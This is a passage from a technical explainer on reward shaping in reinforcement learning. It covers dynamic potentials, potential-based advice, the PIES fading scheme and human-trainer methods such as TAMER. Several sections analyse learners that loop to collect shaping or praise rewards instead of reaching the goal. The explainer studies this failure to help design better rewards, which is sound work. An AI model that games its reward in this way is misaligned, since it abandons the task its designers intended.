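The comparisons also show how much of the gain came from the reward. A learner with the same shaping reward but no subgoal as input did nearly as well as the full method on the key-and-door task and equally well in the maze. It struggled when the layout varied more, and it could not adapt to new hazards in the lava task. Another method received subgoals from the same planner but no shaping reward, and it also eventually learned the key-and-door task. Both methods quickly fell behind the full method as the rooms grew.

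Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so unlimited training would overcome even a very inaccurate sketch. But the guarantee requires the potential to be set to zero when an episode ends in failure or runs out of time, and their published algorithm has no rule that does this.

Jewett and Saisubramanian also describe the easy mistake of drawing a sketch that treats a grid cell containing a door as one state. The door does not fill the cell, so a robot there may be on either side of it. Because the sketch does not record which side the robot is on, the planner may send it to a subgoal it cannot reach when the door is locked. They fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

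## Adjusting the reward values during training

A designer who cannot draw a rough sketch of a task may still know which direction is better. On Laud's 100 by 100 grid, the robot travels from the lower left corner to the upper right, so "moving up or right is good" is always true. The phrase implies a positive reward for those moves but doesn't specify its size, which could be 1 or 1,000.

A description of intended behaviour can fit a whole family of reward functions. Laud writes that the knowledge may be disjunctive, so that several mutually exclusive reward functions fit it, or qualitative, so that it fits every function of a certain form, whatever the values of its parameters. Choosing the best member of the family is a second learning problem inside the first, and the program can solve it using its early experience of the task. Laud calls this dynamic shaping.

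Adjusting the reward during training is worthwhile only if choosing the reward is much easier than solving the task. Laud warns that the learner may not reinforce any one strategy consistently while the reward keeps changing. A dynamic method therefore needs a quick way to adjust the reward and a rule for when the learner should start receiving it.

### Building a potential from judgments of moves

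One of Laud's methods learns a potential for each state, starting from zero. The designer supplies a test for whether the description applies to the path just taken, and a verdict *A* on that path: 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. When the description applies, the state at the end of the path becomes a subgoal, and the program updates its potential:

Φ(*s′*) ← Φ(*s′*) + α[Φ(*s*₀) + *A*Δ − γⁿΦ(*s′*)].

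Here *s*₀ is the previous subgoal, *n* is the number of steps since then, Δ is the amount a good path should earn, and α is the step size. The bracket reaches zero when γⁿΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*₀), the shaping reward for the whole path, equals *A*Δ.

On the grid, every move up or right counts as a good path of one step. Laud set α to 0.5, Δ to 35 and γ to 0.99. Suppose the robot starts at Corner, moves right to East and then up to Northeast, and makes the first of these moves again in the next episode:

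| Move | Calculation | New potential |
|---|---|---|
| Corner to East | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 35 − 0) | Φ(East) = 17.5 |
| East to Northeast | 0 + 0.5 × (17.5 + 35 − 0) | Φ(Northeast) = 26.25 |
| Corner to East again | 17.5 + 0.5 × (0 + 35 − 0.99 × 17.5) | Φ(East) = 26.34 |

With more visits, East's potential settles at 35/0.99, or about 35.4, and Northeast's at about 71. Each good move then earns exactly 35. Going back from East to Corner does not trigger an update, but the robot receives a reward of about −35.4 because it loses East's potential.

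If the whole grid settled this way, the potential near the goal would be about 22,000, roughly thirty times the highest true value. The rule accounts for discounting, so even a good move close to the goal earns the full 35.

Laud compared three descriptions, averaging 100 training runs for each. Q-learning converged in about 800,000 actions when both "right" and "up" were rewarded. It needed about 3.5 million when only one of them was, with no significant difference between the two directions. The slower learning fits the arithmetic, because when only moves to the right are rewarded, all cells in a column settle at the same potential, so the shaping gives the robot no reason to prefer up to down.

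These times match those of the fixed potentials with reward horizons of about 12 and 34, but Laud cautions that the learned potentials may have had shorter horizons, because the totals include the time the potentials took to become useful. In preliminary trials, the results were not sensitive to step sizes between 0.3 and 0.9, or to values of Δ above 5.

The learner with both directions rewarded was about as fast as the best one with rough, fixed subgoals. All the learners with wider spacings were slower than any of the dynamic ones. Laud attributes these results to the continuing adjustment and to the description being correct for every move. However, the fixed subgoals lined only two walls, while the learned potential could cover every cell. A designer could also have calculated the settled potential in advance from the distance, γ and Δ, so this experiment does not show that the adjustment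 was necessary.

### Judgments that form a loop

The robot on the grid moves only up and right, so the updates never return to a cell they have already passed through. The starting corner also keeps its potential of zero, which gives all the other potentials a fixed reference point.

Suppose instead that the description were "keep moving", so that every move counted as good. A robot pacing between two cells would raise their potentials in turn to 17.5, 26.3, 39.5, 50.5 and so on without limit. Laud warns that the potential diverges if the updates form a cycle, and says that any consistent description should prevent a subgoal from gaining potential when it is revisited.

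Even consistent verdicts, such as "up is good and down is bad", can inflate the potentials when γ is below 1. The verdicts cancel over a round trip, but each update moves the new state's potential toward the sum of the previous state's potential and the verdict, divided by γ. Dividing by 0.99 on every move slowly increases both states' potentials. With the same settings as before, a thousand round trips between two cells push both potentials past 4,000. A designer can avoid this by updating only on the good moves, as Laud did.

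### Potentials that never settle

Laud thought it safe to add a changing potential to the native reward from the start, provided that it eventually settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it need not settle. Their shaping reward is

*F* = γΦ(*s′*, *t′*) − Φ(*s*, *t*),

where *t* and *t′* are the times at which the learner arrived in each state. The learner pays back on leaving a state exactly the potential it was credited with on entering. The sum over an episode therefore telescopes as before, and only the potential of the starting state at the starting time remains.

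The timing of the update matters for Laud's rule, which changes the potential of the state the robot has just entered. Suppose the program calculates the reward for entering East while its potential is 0, raises the potential to 17.5, and then subtracts 17.5 when the robot leaves. The visit reduces the robot's total reward by 17.5, even though the move is described as good. To prevent this, the program has to update the potential before calculating the entry reward, or store the value it used on entry and subtract that value when the robot leaves.

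Devlin and Kudenko tested the proof in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the learner entered it. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which encouraged the learner to move away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions, the learners found the 41-step route in both versions, but took longer than learners without shaping did. Neither potential contained useful knowledge, so the test supports the guarantee about the best policy but does not show whether shaping can speed up learning.

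The proof covers infinite sequences of steps, so the potential must still be zero where an episode ends. The random potentials also stayed within fixed limits, unlike those in a cycle of updates.

A changing potential also breaks Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting estimates, because a designer cannot build later changes into the estimates before training begins. Devlin and Kudenko see this as an advantage, since the designer can use new knowledge to guide exploration during training. Changing the potential can also affect the outcome when several learners share a task, although it preserves the Nash equilibria (combinations of policies in which no learner can gain by changing its own policy alone). In a two-player coordination game, unshaped learners settled on the best combination less than 10 per cent of the time. Random potentials raised that rate by changing how the learners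 explored.

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms train repeatedly on experience stored in a replay buffer, so a shaping reward stored under an old potential may be combined with value estimates that reflect a newer one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* includes replay buffers among the features of modern training that complicate the guarantees. It treats the relationship between the reward's speed of adaptation and training stability as unresolved.

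### Fitting a reward for a walking machine

A learned potential needs a number for every state. Laud's other method instead uses a progress estimator, a function with perhaps two or three parameters that scores every step directly, as a rough substitute for opportunity value. He fitted the parameters with phantom induction, a technique developed by Mark Brodie and Laud's supervisor, Gerald DeJong. After each step, the program uses the description to estimate the error in the function's score, and saves the corrected score as a "phantom" example. It then combines many of these examples into new parameter values.

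Laud tried this on a simulated walking machine with two legs joined by a horizontal bar. Each leg is fixed to a foot shaped like a section of a sphere, with its weight below the sphere's centre, so the machine tends to return upright. It can lean forward and back, rock from side to side and swing the free leg, but it cannot twist. The motors for rocking and swinging are too weak to force it along a chosen path, so it has to build up a rocking motion from a standstill and time its leg swings to match.

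Once per step, just after the weight shifted to the other foot, the learner chose from four rocking forces and four swinging forces. An episode lasted about 60 seconds, or thirty choices. The native reward depended on the length of each step, so feedback arrived immediately but did not show whether a long step would lead to a stumble.

Laud knew that good walking combines rocking with swinging, and turned this into a penalty for missing two target amplitudes:

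*F* = −(|*a*ᵣ − *A*ᵣ| + |*a*ₛ − *A*ₛ|).

The lowercase letters are the rocking and swinging amplitudes of the step just taken, in radians, and the capitals are the targets. This reward lacks policy invariance because nothing later cancels the penalty for a step. If the targets are wrong, the best policy for *R + F* may cover less distance in order to match them more closely.

To choose the targets, he used a second description, "scuffing feet is bad". He scored each step by its walking speed minus the speed at which the swinging leg hit the ground. A low score meant the penalty should be large. Phantom induction compared this penalty with the one the current targets gave, split the difference between the penalties across the two targets, and averaged the results. Because both targets received a share of the same error, each correction moved them in the same direction, whether the leg had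 swung too far or not far enough.

The fitting took 500 episodes and about 15,000 phantom examples. During this time the walker acted at random and received only the native reward, so early mistakes in *F* could do no harm. After that, Laud fixed the targets and added *F* to the native reward.

He compared this dynamic shaping with static shaping, which used the initial targets throughout, and with no shaping. The "control" targets came from the best walker he had trained without shaping, so a designer would not normally have them. The other three sets of targets were guesses. The table shows the penalty each set imposes on a step with the control amplitudes, and the approximate distance walked per episode late in training, averaged over ten runs.

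| Initial targets (rock, swing) | Penalty for a control step | Static shaping | Dynamic shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (0.15, 1.02) | 0 | 12 m | 12 m |
| Small (0.05, 0.2) | 0.92 | 3 m | 11.5 m |
| Medium (0.1, 0.5) | 0.57 | 7 m | 11.5 m |
| Large (0.3, 1.2) | 0.33 | 12.5 m | 13 m |

Without shaping, the walker quickly learned to stumble forward about 6 metres, then slowly improved to about 12 metres by episode 10,000. Static shaping with the small targets was therefore worse than no shaping. At 12 metres per episode, an average step covers 0.4 metres. If the native reward is the distance in metres, the small targets penalise a good step by more than twice its native reward.

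The large targets were also wrong, but they did no such damage because they still pushed the walker toward longer swings, while the small and medium targets discouraged the swings it needed. When a designer has to guess a target, the direction of the error seems to matter more here than its size.

Dynamic shaping compensated for bad initial guesses. Whichever targets the walker started with, its performance dropped when the fitted reward first took effect after 500 episodes, then climbed past 11 metres sooner than without shaping. Laud does not report the fitted targets, so we can't tell how close they came to the control values. The final distances still varied somewhat with the initial guess, so the fit may not have fully removed its influence. Laud recommends static shaping when the numbers are known with confidence, and dynamic shaping when only qualitative knowledge is available.

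Laud and DeJong had already compared the same three conditions in 2002 on a simulated walker, with prior knowledge of varying accuracy. They concluded that dynamic shaping can greatly improve learning "in the appropriate context". For the walker, that context included a lot of prior design, since Laud supplied the form of the penalty and a sensible way to judge a step, leaving only two numbers to fit.

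Laud then made the task harder by adding random variation to the motor forces and describing the walker's state in finer detail. The finer description raised the number of state-action combinations from 32,000 to about 945,000. After 10,000 episodes, the unshaped walker covered less than 8 metres and the dynamically shaped one more than 10. The shaped walker needed 2,000 episodes to beat the best unshaped policy. But Laud started from the large targets, which had worked well without fitting, and did not test static shaping here, so the gain may not have come from the adjustment. He also had to divide *F* by four, because the full penalty made learning erratic when a good action had an unlucky result. The fitting procedure therefore had not determined how much weight to give the shaping reward relative to the native one.

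### Learning how much weight a reward deserves

Later methods learn that weight. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a shaping reward *f* that may be useful, useless or harmful, and train on

*R*(*s, a*) + *z*(*s, a*)*f*(*s, a*),

where *z* is a learned weight that can differ between states and actions. There are two levels of learning. The lower level trains the policy on this combined reward. The upper level adjusts *z* to increase the native return of the resulting policy. In one version, the program works out how a slightly different weight would have changed the latest policy update, and then moves the weight in the direction that would have raised the native return.

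The first test of this method used the pole-balancing task, with a native reward of −1 for dropping the pole and a shaping reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens it. The learned weights stayed positive, and in two versions of the method they rose from 1 to about 1.5 and 1.8. The next test reversed the shaping reward, penalising the learner by 0.1 for straightening the pole. Adding this penalty at full strength kept performance low throughout training. By contrast, the learned weights turned negative, so the learner was rewarded for straightening the pole, and two of the three versions kept it up for about 180 of a possible 200 steps when the learner could vary its force continuously.

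A single weight for all states worked better and faster in both of these tests, because the advice was either right everywhere or wrong everywhere. When Hu and colleagues made the advice helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left, the single weight did worse than weights that vary by state. A designer who suspects that a description is right only in some situations has more reason to use varying weights, despite the extra parameters.

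They also gave simulated robots a shaping reward for using little force, which conflicted with moving well. On a hopping robot, two versions of the method first reduced the force and then increased it again, and ended with much better results than the alternatives.

None of this requires the shaping to be potential-based. The protection comes from judging the weights by the native reward, so the learner has to receive that reward often enough. A learner balancing a pole receives it in every failed episode, when the pole drops. If the native reward appears only after a long and lucky search, the upper level can't judge the weights until then.

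*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a condition for such two-level problems to be well defined. Each shaping reward must have a single best policy, or all its best policies must earn the same native return. With a bonus of about 2.1 for moving from Far to Near, the corridor robot does equally well under the shaped reward by docking or by shuttling forever. But starting from Far, docking earns a native return of 9 and shuttling earns 0, so the bonus has no single score at the upper level.

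The upper-level score can also measure something other than performance on the training task. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the shaped reward according to a validation score, so that the policy will also do well in environments it didn't train in. In language-model training, *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) searches for the best weights on scores that estimate how much each word or word fragment contributed to the overall reward.

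Some recent methods replace this search with a rule. *LaGEA* (2025) trains simulated robot arms with feedback from a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text. The feedback counts only when the task reward signals failure, and its weight shrinks as the success rate rises. This limits the feedback's influence on a competent learner, but if the feedback itself prevents success, its weight stays high.

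*LLM-ALSO* (2026) changes the weights on six potential-based components during training, favouring exploration early and progress in collecting items later. A weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential, so Devlin and Kudenko's theorem can cover these changes, provided the shaping reward for leaving a state subtracts the potential that state had when the learner entered it. Because the method is for several learners in a shared task, the theorem preserves the set of Nash equilibria.

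In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) instead learns the shaping function on 64 other tasks, then freezes it and gives it a fixed weight of 0.3 while a language model trains. The function's inputs come from a frozen copy of the language model. The trained model won 90.8 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. It won 87.1 per cent when the inputs came from the model in training, which made the shaping reward drift as the model changed.

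Chu's shaping can change which answer scores best, as shaping did with Grześ's two goals. Chu also claims that the shaping preserves the best policy, because the sum depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished answer, which the policy chooses, and nothing in the method sets that state's potential to zero.

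## Turning advice about actions into rewards

"Push the cart the way the pole leans" is sound advice for the pole-balancing task, but it names an action rather than a state to reach. A potential over states can distinguish the two pushes only by the states they lead to. To express the advice in that form, the designer would have to work out how each push moves the cart and the pole, and may not know this even if they know which push is right. If two actions lead to the same state, no potential over states can distinguish them.

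A designer could instead add a fixed bonus for every advised push. This avoids the calculation but no longer guarantees that the best policies stay the same.

### Potentials for state-action pairs

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a potential Φ(*s, a*) to each pair of state and action. They proposed two ways of turning it into a reward:

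- Look-ahead advice: *F* = γΦ(*s′, a′*) − Φ(*s, a*), where *a′* is the action the learner takes next.
- Look-back advice: *F* = Φ(*s, a*) − Φ(*s*₋, *a*₋)/γ, where *s*₋ and *a*₋ are the previous state and action. On the first step, the previous potential counts as zero.

The corridor with the states Far, Near and Dock shows how they differ. Suppose the designer advises "go forward at Far" by setting Φ(Far, forward) = 1 and every other potential to 0. Docking earns 10 and γ = 0.9, as before.

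| Route from Far | Native return | Look-ahead rewards | Return with look-ahead | Look-back rewards | Return with look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward, forward | 9 | −1, 0 | 8 | 1, −1.11 | 9 |
| back, forward, forward | 8.1 | 0.9, −1, 0 | 8.1 | 0, 1, −1.11 | 8.1 |

With look-ahead advice, the route that wastes a step has the higher return. The shaping rewards telescope as usual, leaving −Φ(*s, a*), which depends on the action. This potential therefore lowers the value of the advised action most, whereas a potential over states lowers the value of every action in a state equally.

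The learner therefore has to choose the action with the highest *Q*(*s, a*) + Φ(*s, a*), rather than the highest *Q*(*s, a*). At Far, this compares 8 + 1 with 8.1 + 0, which restores the correct order. Unlike a potential over states, this rule also lets the advice work before the learner has tried anything. If all estimates start at zero, forward scores 1 and back scores 0, so the robot goes forward on its first move.

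This learner behaves like an unshaped one whose estimate for each action starts at Φ(*s, a*), by the argument behind Wiewiora's equivalence, so the advice is again only a first guess. If an update moves the estimate all the way to its target, one unrewarded trip from Far to Near lowers the estimate for forward to −1. Adding the potential back gives 0, which means that the update has erased the advice. The advice lasts longer if the potentials are on the scale of the true action values, such as 9 for forward at Far and 10 for forward at Near, but the designer then needs to know roughly what those values are.

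Look-back advice gives a bonus for the advised action immediately and offsets it with a deduction one step later. The deduction of 1.11 at Near is the same whichever action the robot chooses there, so the learner can select actions in the ordinary way. But a robot that reached Near by another route would not receive the deduction, and because the state doesn't record the previous action, the deduction looks like random variation in the reward. The final action of an episode also needs a potential of zero, since no later step offsets its bonus.

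Actor-critic methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and use value estimates to judge them, can also use either look-ahead or look-back advice. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), the learner must add the potential back when it updates its policy with look-ahead advice, while with look-back advice the update already matches the standard one on average. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that look-back advice could perform better because it does not involve estimating a future action.

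### A reward with the wrong sign

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem illustrated by the −1 for going forward at Far. An expert who wants to encourage action *a* in state *s* will naturally set Φ(*s, a*) = 1 and leave every other value at zero. Without discounting, look-ahead advice then penalises the favoured action with a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1, unless the learner next repeats the same action in the same state.

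Adding the potential back during action selection cancels the −1, but a learner that skips this step is likely to do the opposite of the advice. The expert could also correct the sign by raising the potentials of the state-action pairs that follow, but this again requires knowing which state the action leads to.

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to specify the shaping reward itself, and a program to find potentials that produce it. Call the expert's reward *A*(*s, a*), for example 1 for an advised action and 0 for any other. Their program learns a second value function, Φ, alongside the main one. It starts at zero, and each step goes as follows:

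1. The learner takes action *a* in state *s*, reaches *s′* and chooses its next action *a′*.
2. The program moves Φ(*s, a*) part of the way toward −*A*(*s, a*) + γΦ(*s′, a′*).
3. It calculates the shaping reward as γΦ(*s′, a′*) − Φ(*s, a*), using the updated function for the first term and the old value for the second.
4. The learner updates its main estimate with the native reward plus this shaping reward.

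The minus sign in the second step solves the sign problem. Suppose the advice gives 1 for every forward move in the corridor and the robot always goes forward. Φ(Near, forward) settles at −1, and Φ(Far, forward) settles at −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The shaping reward for going forward at Far is then 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1, the reward the advice gives for that move.

If chance affects the next state or action, the shaping reward matches the advice only on average. Because Φ is trained on negated advice, the reward exceeds the advice when the learner lands somewhere with less advised behaviour ahead than expected. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead describe the deviation as a bias toward steps that turn out better than expected.

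### The grid and the pole

The first test was a simplified version of the bicycle task. The learner had to cross a 20 by 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward only at the goal and at most 10,000 steps per episode. The advice assigned a value of 1 to every move right or down. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran 50 repetitions of 100 episodes each with Sarsa, which updates each estimate using the action the learner takes next.

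When they added the advice directly to the native reward, performance got worse over time, because the learner found a way to collect the advice reward repeatedly and stopped pursuing the goal. With the learned potential, the same advice made learning much faster than it was without shaping. They note that a fixed potential equal to the sum of the two coordinates does better at the start, because the program doesn't have to learn it. If advice about actions translates easily into advice about places, the older method of using a fixed potential is the better choice.

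The second test was pole balancing, with a penalty for dropping the pole and a limit of 10,000 steps. The advice was turned into a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows the average number of steps per episode in the last tenth of training, again over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

| Learner | With its own best γ | With γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 5,115 | 5,115 |
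| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Learned potential | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Adding the advice directly to the reward worked well here because the learner can only keep collecting the advice reward if it does the task of keeping the pole up. It still changes the best policy slightly, because the learner gets no advice reward when the pole is perfectly upright and so gets more reward by letting it wobble.

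The sign problem arises in the third learner, which used the advice itself as a look-ahead potential. Given the same next action, each advised push earned 0.1 less than the opposite push. The description of this learner does not mention adding the potential back during action selection, so the wrong sign may explain why it collapsed at γ = 0.8. However, it did far better at γ = 0.99.

The learned potential had the highest average in both columns. It worked best with its own discount factor set to 0.4, which keeps the potentials small and lets them settle quickly. No potential can go below −0.17 at γ = 0.4, compared with −10 at γ = 0.99. A discount factor this low would normally make a learner short-sighted, but Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this matters less when shaping has shortened the reward horizon.

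### Where the guarantee breaks down

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that their method leaves the best policies unchanged as long as Φ starts at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that it does not.

The mistake concerns which potential remains when the sum telescopes. If the sum starts at the beginning of training, the remainder is the initial potential, which is zero for every action. But the learner also chooses actions at every later step, and a sum that starts at time *t* leaves −Φ(*s, a*), evaluated at *t*, which by then differs between actions. Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials avoid this because they depend only on the state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also notes that the conversion preserves the best policy for the first action of a trajectory, but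 that later actions may not be optimal.

The corridor calculation leads to the same conclusion more directly. Once Φ has settled, the shaping reward equals the advice on average, so the learner trains on the native reward plus the advice. This scheme failed on the grid, and the potentials only delay its effect.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated this on a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal earned 1, γ was 0.3, and a deliberately bad adviser gave 1 for every move away from the goal. Once the potentials have settled, a learner next to the goal gets a return of 1 for finishing. If it repeatedly moves away and comes back instead, its return is 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the shortest route, and raising the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help. An unshaped learner converged to that route without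 difficulty.

The original experiments did not reveal the problem, partly because they used only good advice. Slow learning of Φ may also have hidden it. On the 20 by 20 grid, a robot at the right-hand edge can keep choosing "right". If the edge blocks it, each attempt counts as advised, and the advice alone is worth 100 in the long run, compared with about 34 for walking to a goal with a reward of 1. Adding the advice directly gives the robot 1 for each attempt from the beginning. With the learned potential, at the step size Harutyunyan and colleagues used, the shaping reward for this action starts slightly negative and becomes positive only after about 95 attempts in a row. A hundred episodes may have been too few for the robot to get stuck repeating "right".

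One correction is to add the current potential back during action selection, as look-ahead advice requires. Behboudian and colleagues found that this let the learner find the shortest route again under bad advice, but made it slower under good advice than a learner with no advice.

The first visit to an advised action shows why. All potentials are zero, so the shaping reward is zero and the main estimate doesn't change. The program then lowers Φ for that action to, say, −0.1. The next time the learner is in that state, it compares 0 − 0.1 for the advised action with 0 for an untried one, and avoids the advised action. Later shaping rewards gradually make up for this, but Φ keeps falling in the meantime. Even without the lag, adding the potential back would remove everything the advice contributed, so the learner could at best match a learner without advice.

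### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward alone. The learner keeps two value functions. *Q* learns only from the native reward, and a second function, here called *G*, learns how much advice the learner can expect to collect after each action. When it isn't exploring at random, the learner takes the action with the highest

*Q*(*s, a*) + ξ*G*(*s, a*).

In policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/*C* after each episode until it reaches zero. The learner then acts on *Q* alone, so it converges to the best policy under the same conditions as an ordinary learner. The advice can affect only which experiences the learner has gathered by then.

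On the small grid, PIES found the shortest route with either adviser, and good advice sped up learning a little. The gains were clearer on the 20 by 20 grid and on a pole-balancing task limited to 200 steps, where PIES learned faster than both the unshaped learner and the corrected 2015 method.

These results depend on choosing the fade to suit the advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of *C* and reported the best, which on the small grid was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer usually doesn't know in advance whether the advice is good or bad. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, raised this objection to the fixed schedule and let the learner decide during training.

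In the simplest of the three methods, the learner tosses a coin before each episode to decide whether to follow *Q* or the advice. It permanently stops using the advice when the average return from following it falls below the average from following *Q*. The other two methods use past returns to predict how well each option will perform in the remaining episodes, assuming that returns keep improving with practice.

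Prediction matters when advice is helpful at first and limiting later. Satsangi and Behboudian tested this on a grid where the far corner gave a reward of 100 and a nearer corner only 5, with advice that led to the nearer one. A selection rule that mostly repeated whichever choice had earned the most reward so far kept following the advice, because doing so earned a reward before *Q* had learned to reach the far corner. The two predictive methods found the better route, one almost as fast as a learner without advice and the other more slowly. When the advice was to go directly away from the goal, the predictive methods lost some time before ignoring it, while the coin-toss method ignored it from the start.

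### When fading the reward removes too much

PIES relies on the learner being able to learn from the native reward alone once the advice has gone. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested a modified version on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are very hard to find. Their extra reward was a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations rather than advice about actions, and the fading weight multiplied this bonus directly instead of a separate value function.

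The modified PIES did well at first, and Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the usual weight on the bonus being too high. Performance then dropped as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. This test doesn't show that fading advice about actions would fail similarly, but a designer should check that the native reward can sustain the behaviour before removing the advice.

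They also tested methods that give a bonus and subtract it later. The best one subtracted it after one step, using the look-back advice formula with the bonus as the potential, but still did significantly worse than the plain bonus. Waiting until the end of the episode was worse still, because the amount subtracted has to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a thousand-step episode becomes a final penalty of about 23,000. In this game, such penalties prevented the learner from ever scoring.

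*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that readers sometimes take Ng and colleagues' theorem to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based. Forbes and colleagues' method allows other bonuses by using knowledge of the native values. It estimates the native return and the bonus return separately, and changes the bonus only when it would reverse the judgment of an action based on native return. In the corridor, going back at Far is worth 0.9 less than going forward, so the method lets the bonus favour going back by anything less than 0.9 and trims any excess. A bonus based on a potential over states could not favour either action overall.

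The proof assumes exact values, but a learner's estimates are poor early in training. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried starting with the uncorrected bonus and gradually introducing the correction. Over 20 runs, this version scored highest, and its improvement over the plain bonus was statistically significant, though not strongly so (*p* = 0.038).

### What each method costs

When there are few enough states to list and the advised actions have rough values, the easiest option is again to set the learner's starting estimates. When the learner uses a neural network, look-ahead advice requires access to the code that selects actions, while look-back advice requires recording the previous step and tolerating noisier rewards.

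A general rule such as the one for the pole doesn't include an estimate of value. Harutyunyan and colleagues' method can use the rule directly, but it requires learning a second value function and is suitable only where permanently adding the advice to the native reward would be acceptable. PIES also requires a second value function, and the learner follows advice that may be bad for part of the training. If enough training remains after the advice fades out for the learner to recover, a wrong rule only delays learning.

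## Scoring single steps: human trainers and language-model reasoning

A designer can also have a person or a model score each step as the learner takes it. A person might press one of two keys on a keyboard, while a model might grade each line of a mathematical argument. A score of +1 could mean that the step was correct, that it brought an immediate gain, or that it improved the learner's prospects. Paying the toll in the earlier example cost 1 immediately, but a trainer might well approve of it because it was correct and improved the learner's prospects. The learner's behaviour then depends on how it interprets the approval, and most of all on whether it adds up the approvals it expects later.

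### Approval as a complete judgment

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumed that a trainer's signal already takes an action's consequences into account. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, give the example of a trainer who punishes a checkers move because it will lead to trouble, even though it loses no piece. They presented this as an untested conjecture.

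If the trainer has already looked ahead, the learner doesn't need to. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict the trainer's signal for each state and action. At every time step it does the following:

1. It reads any signal the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If there is one, it compares the signal with its prediction and corrects the prediction. It ignores silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.
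3. It takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

TAMER's learner never adds up future signals, so in effect it uses a discount factor of 0. It also ignores the native reward, so the trainer alone decides what counts as good behaviour. TAMER therefore isn't shaping in the sense of training on *R + F*, although its inventors call it that.

Only the order of the predictions matters, so they needn't match the size of the trainer's signals. The learner usually doesn't need random exploration. If it picks a bad action, the trainer punishes it until the prediction for that action falls below the prediction for another, which the learner then tries.

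Timing is harder because people need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and in one test task the learner acted about every 0.15 seconds. TAMER therefore spread each signal evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it, which covers about three actions.

That task was Mountain Car. Nineteen people each trained three learners for 20 episodes, with the first as practice. On average, the learners did better than a version of Sarsa tuned for fast early learning. In the first five episodes, they also beat a version tuned for 20 episodes, and after that the two were about equal. Four of the trainers had no background in computer science, and their learners did at least as well as the others.

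In Tetris, nine people trained TAMER learners that placed less than one piece per second. After two practice runs, the learners were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone could get Sarsa to clear only about 30, after hundreds of games. The best published method learned almost nothing in its first 500 games but eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines per game. Most of the human trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their learner further. TAMER quickly learns what its trainer can recognise as good play, but it has no other information to help it improve beyond that.

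### When the learner adds up approvals

A learner that treats the trainer's signals as ordinary rewards and looks ahead could get past that limit, but Knox and Stone found in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that this usually fails in tasks that end at a goal, because people give too much praise. When it works, a learner rewarded for reaching a goal could find a better route than the trainer knows, or a new one when the old one is blocked.

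Of 46 people who had trained TAMER learners on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. The positive reward did not simply reflect good play, since eight of the Tetris trainers had learners that couldn't clear even ten lines per game.

With so much praise, some loop of actions is likely to earn a positive total. If γ = 1, repeating that loop forever gives an infinite return, which no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed. If γ = 0.99 and the loop earns 0.5 per step on average, the return is 50. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It is the same problem as the bicycle's circling, except that here the rewards come from a person trying to teach the task.

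In their first experiment, the researchers modelled 19 trainers' signals in Mountain Car and used each model as a fixed reward function. They trained learners on each model for 4,000 episodes with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1, ending any episode that reached 400 steps. All 19 models led to the worst possible result with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. The learners collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task, and all five that the researchers watched were moving in loops.

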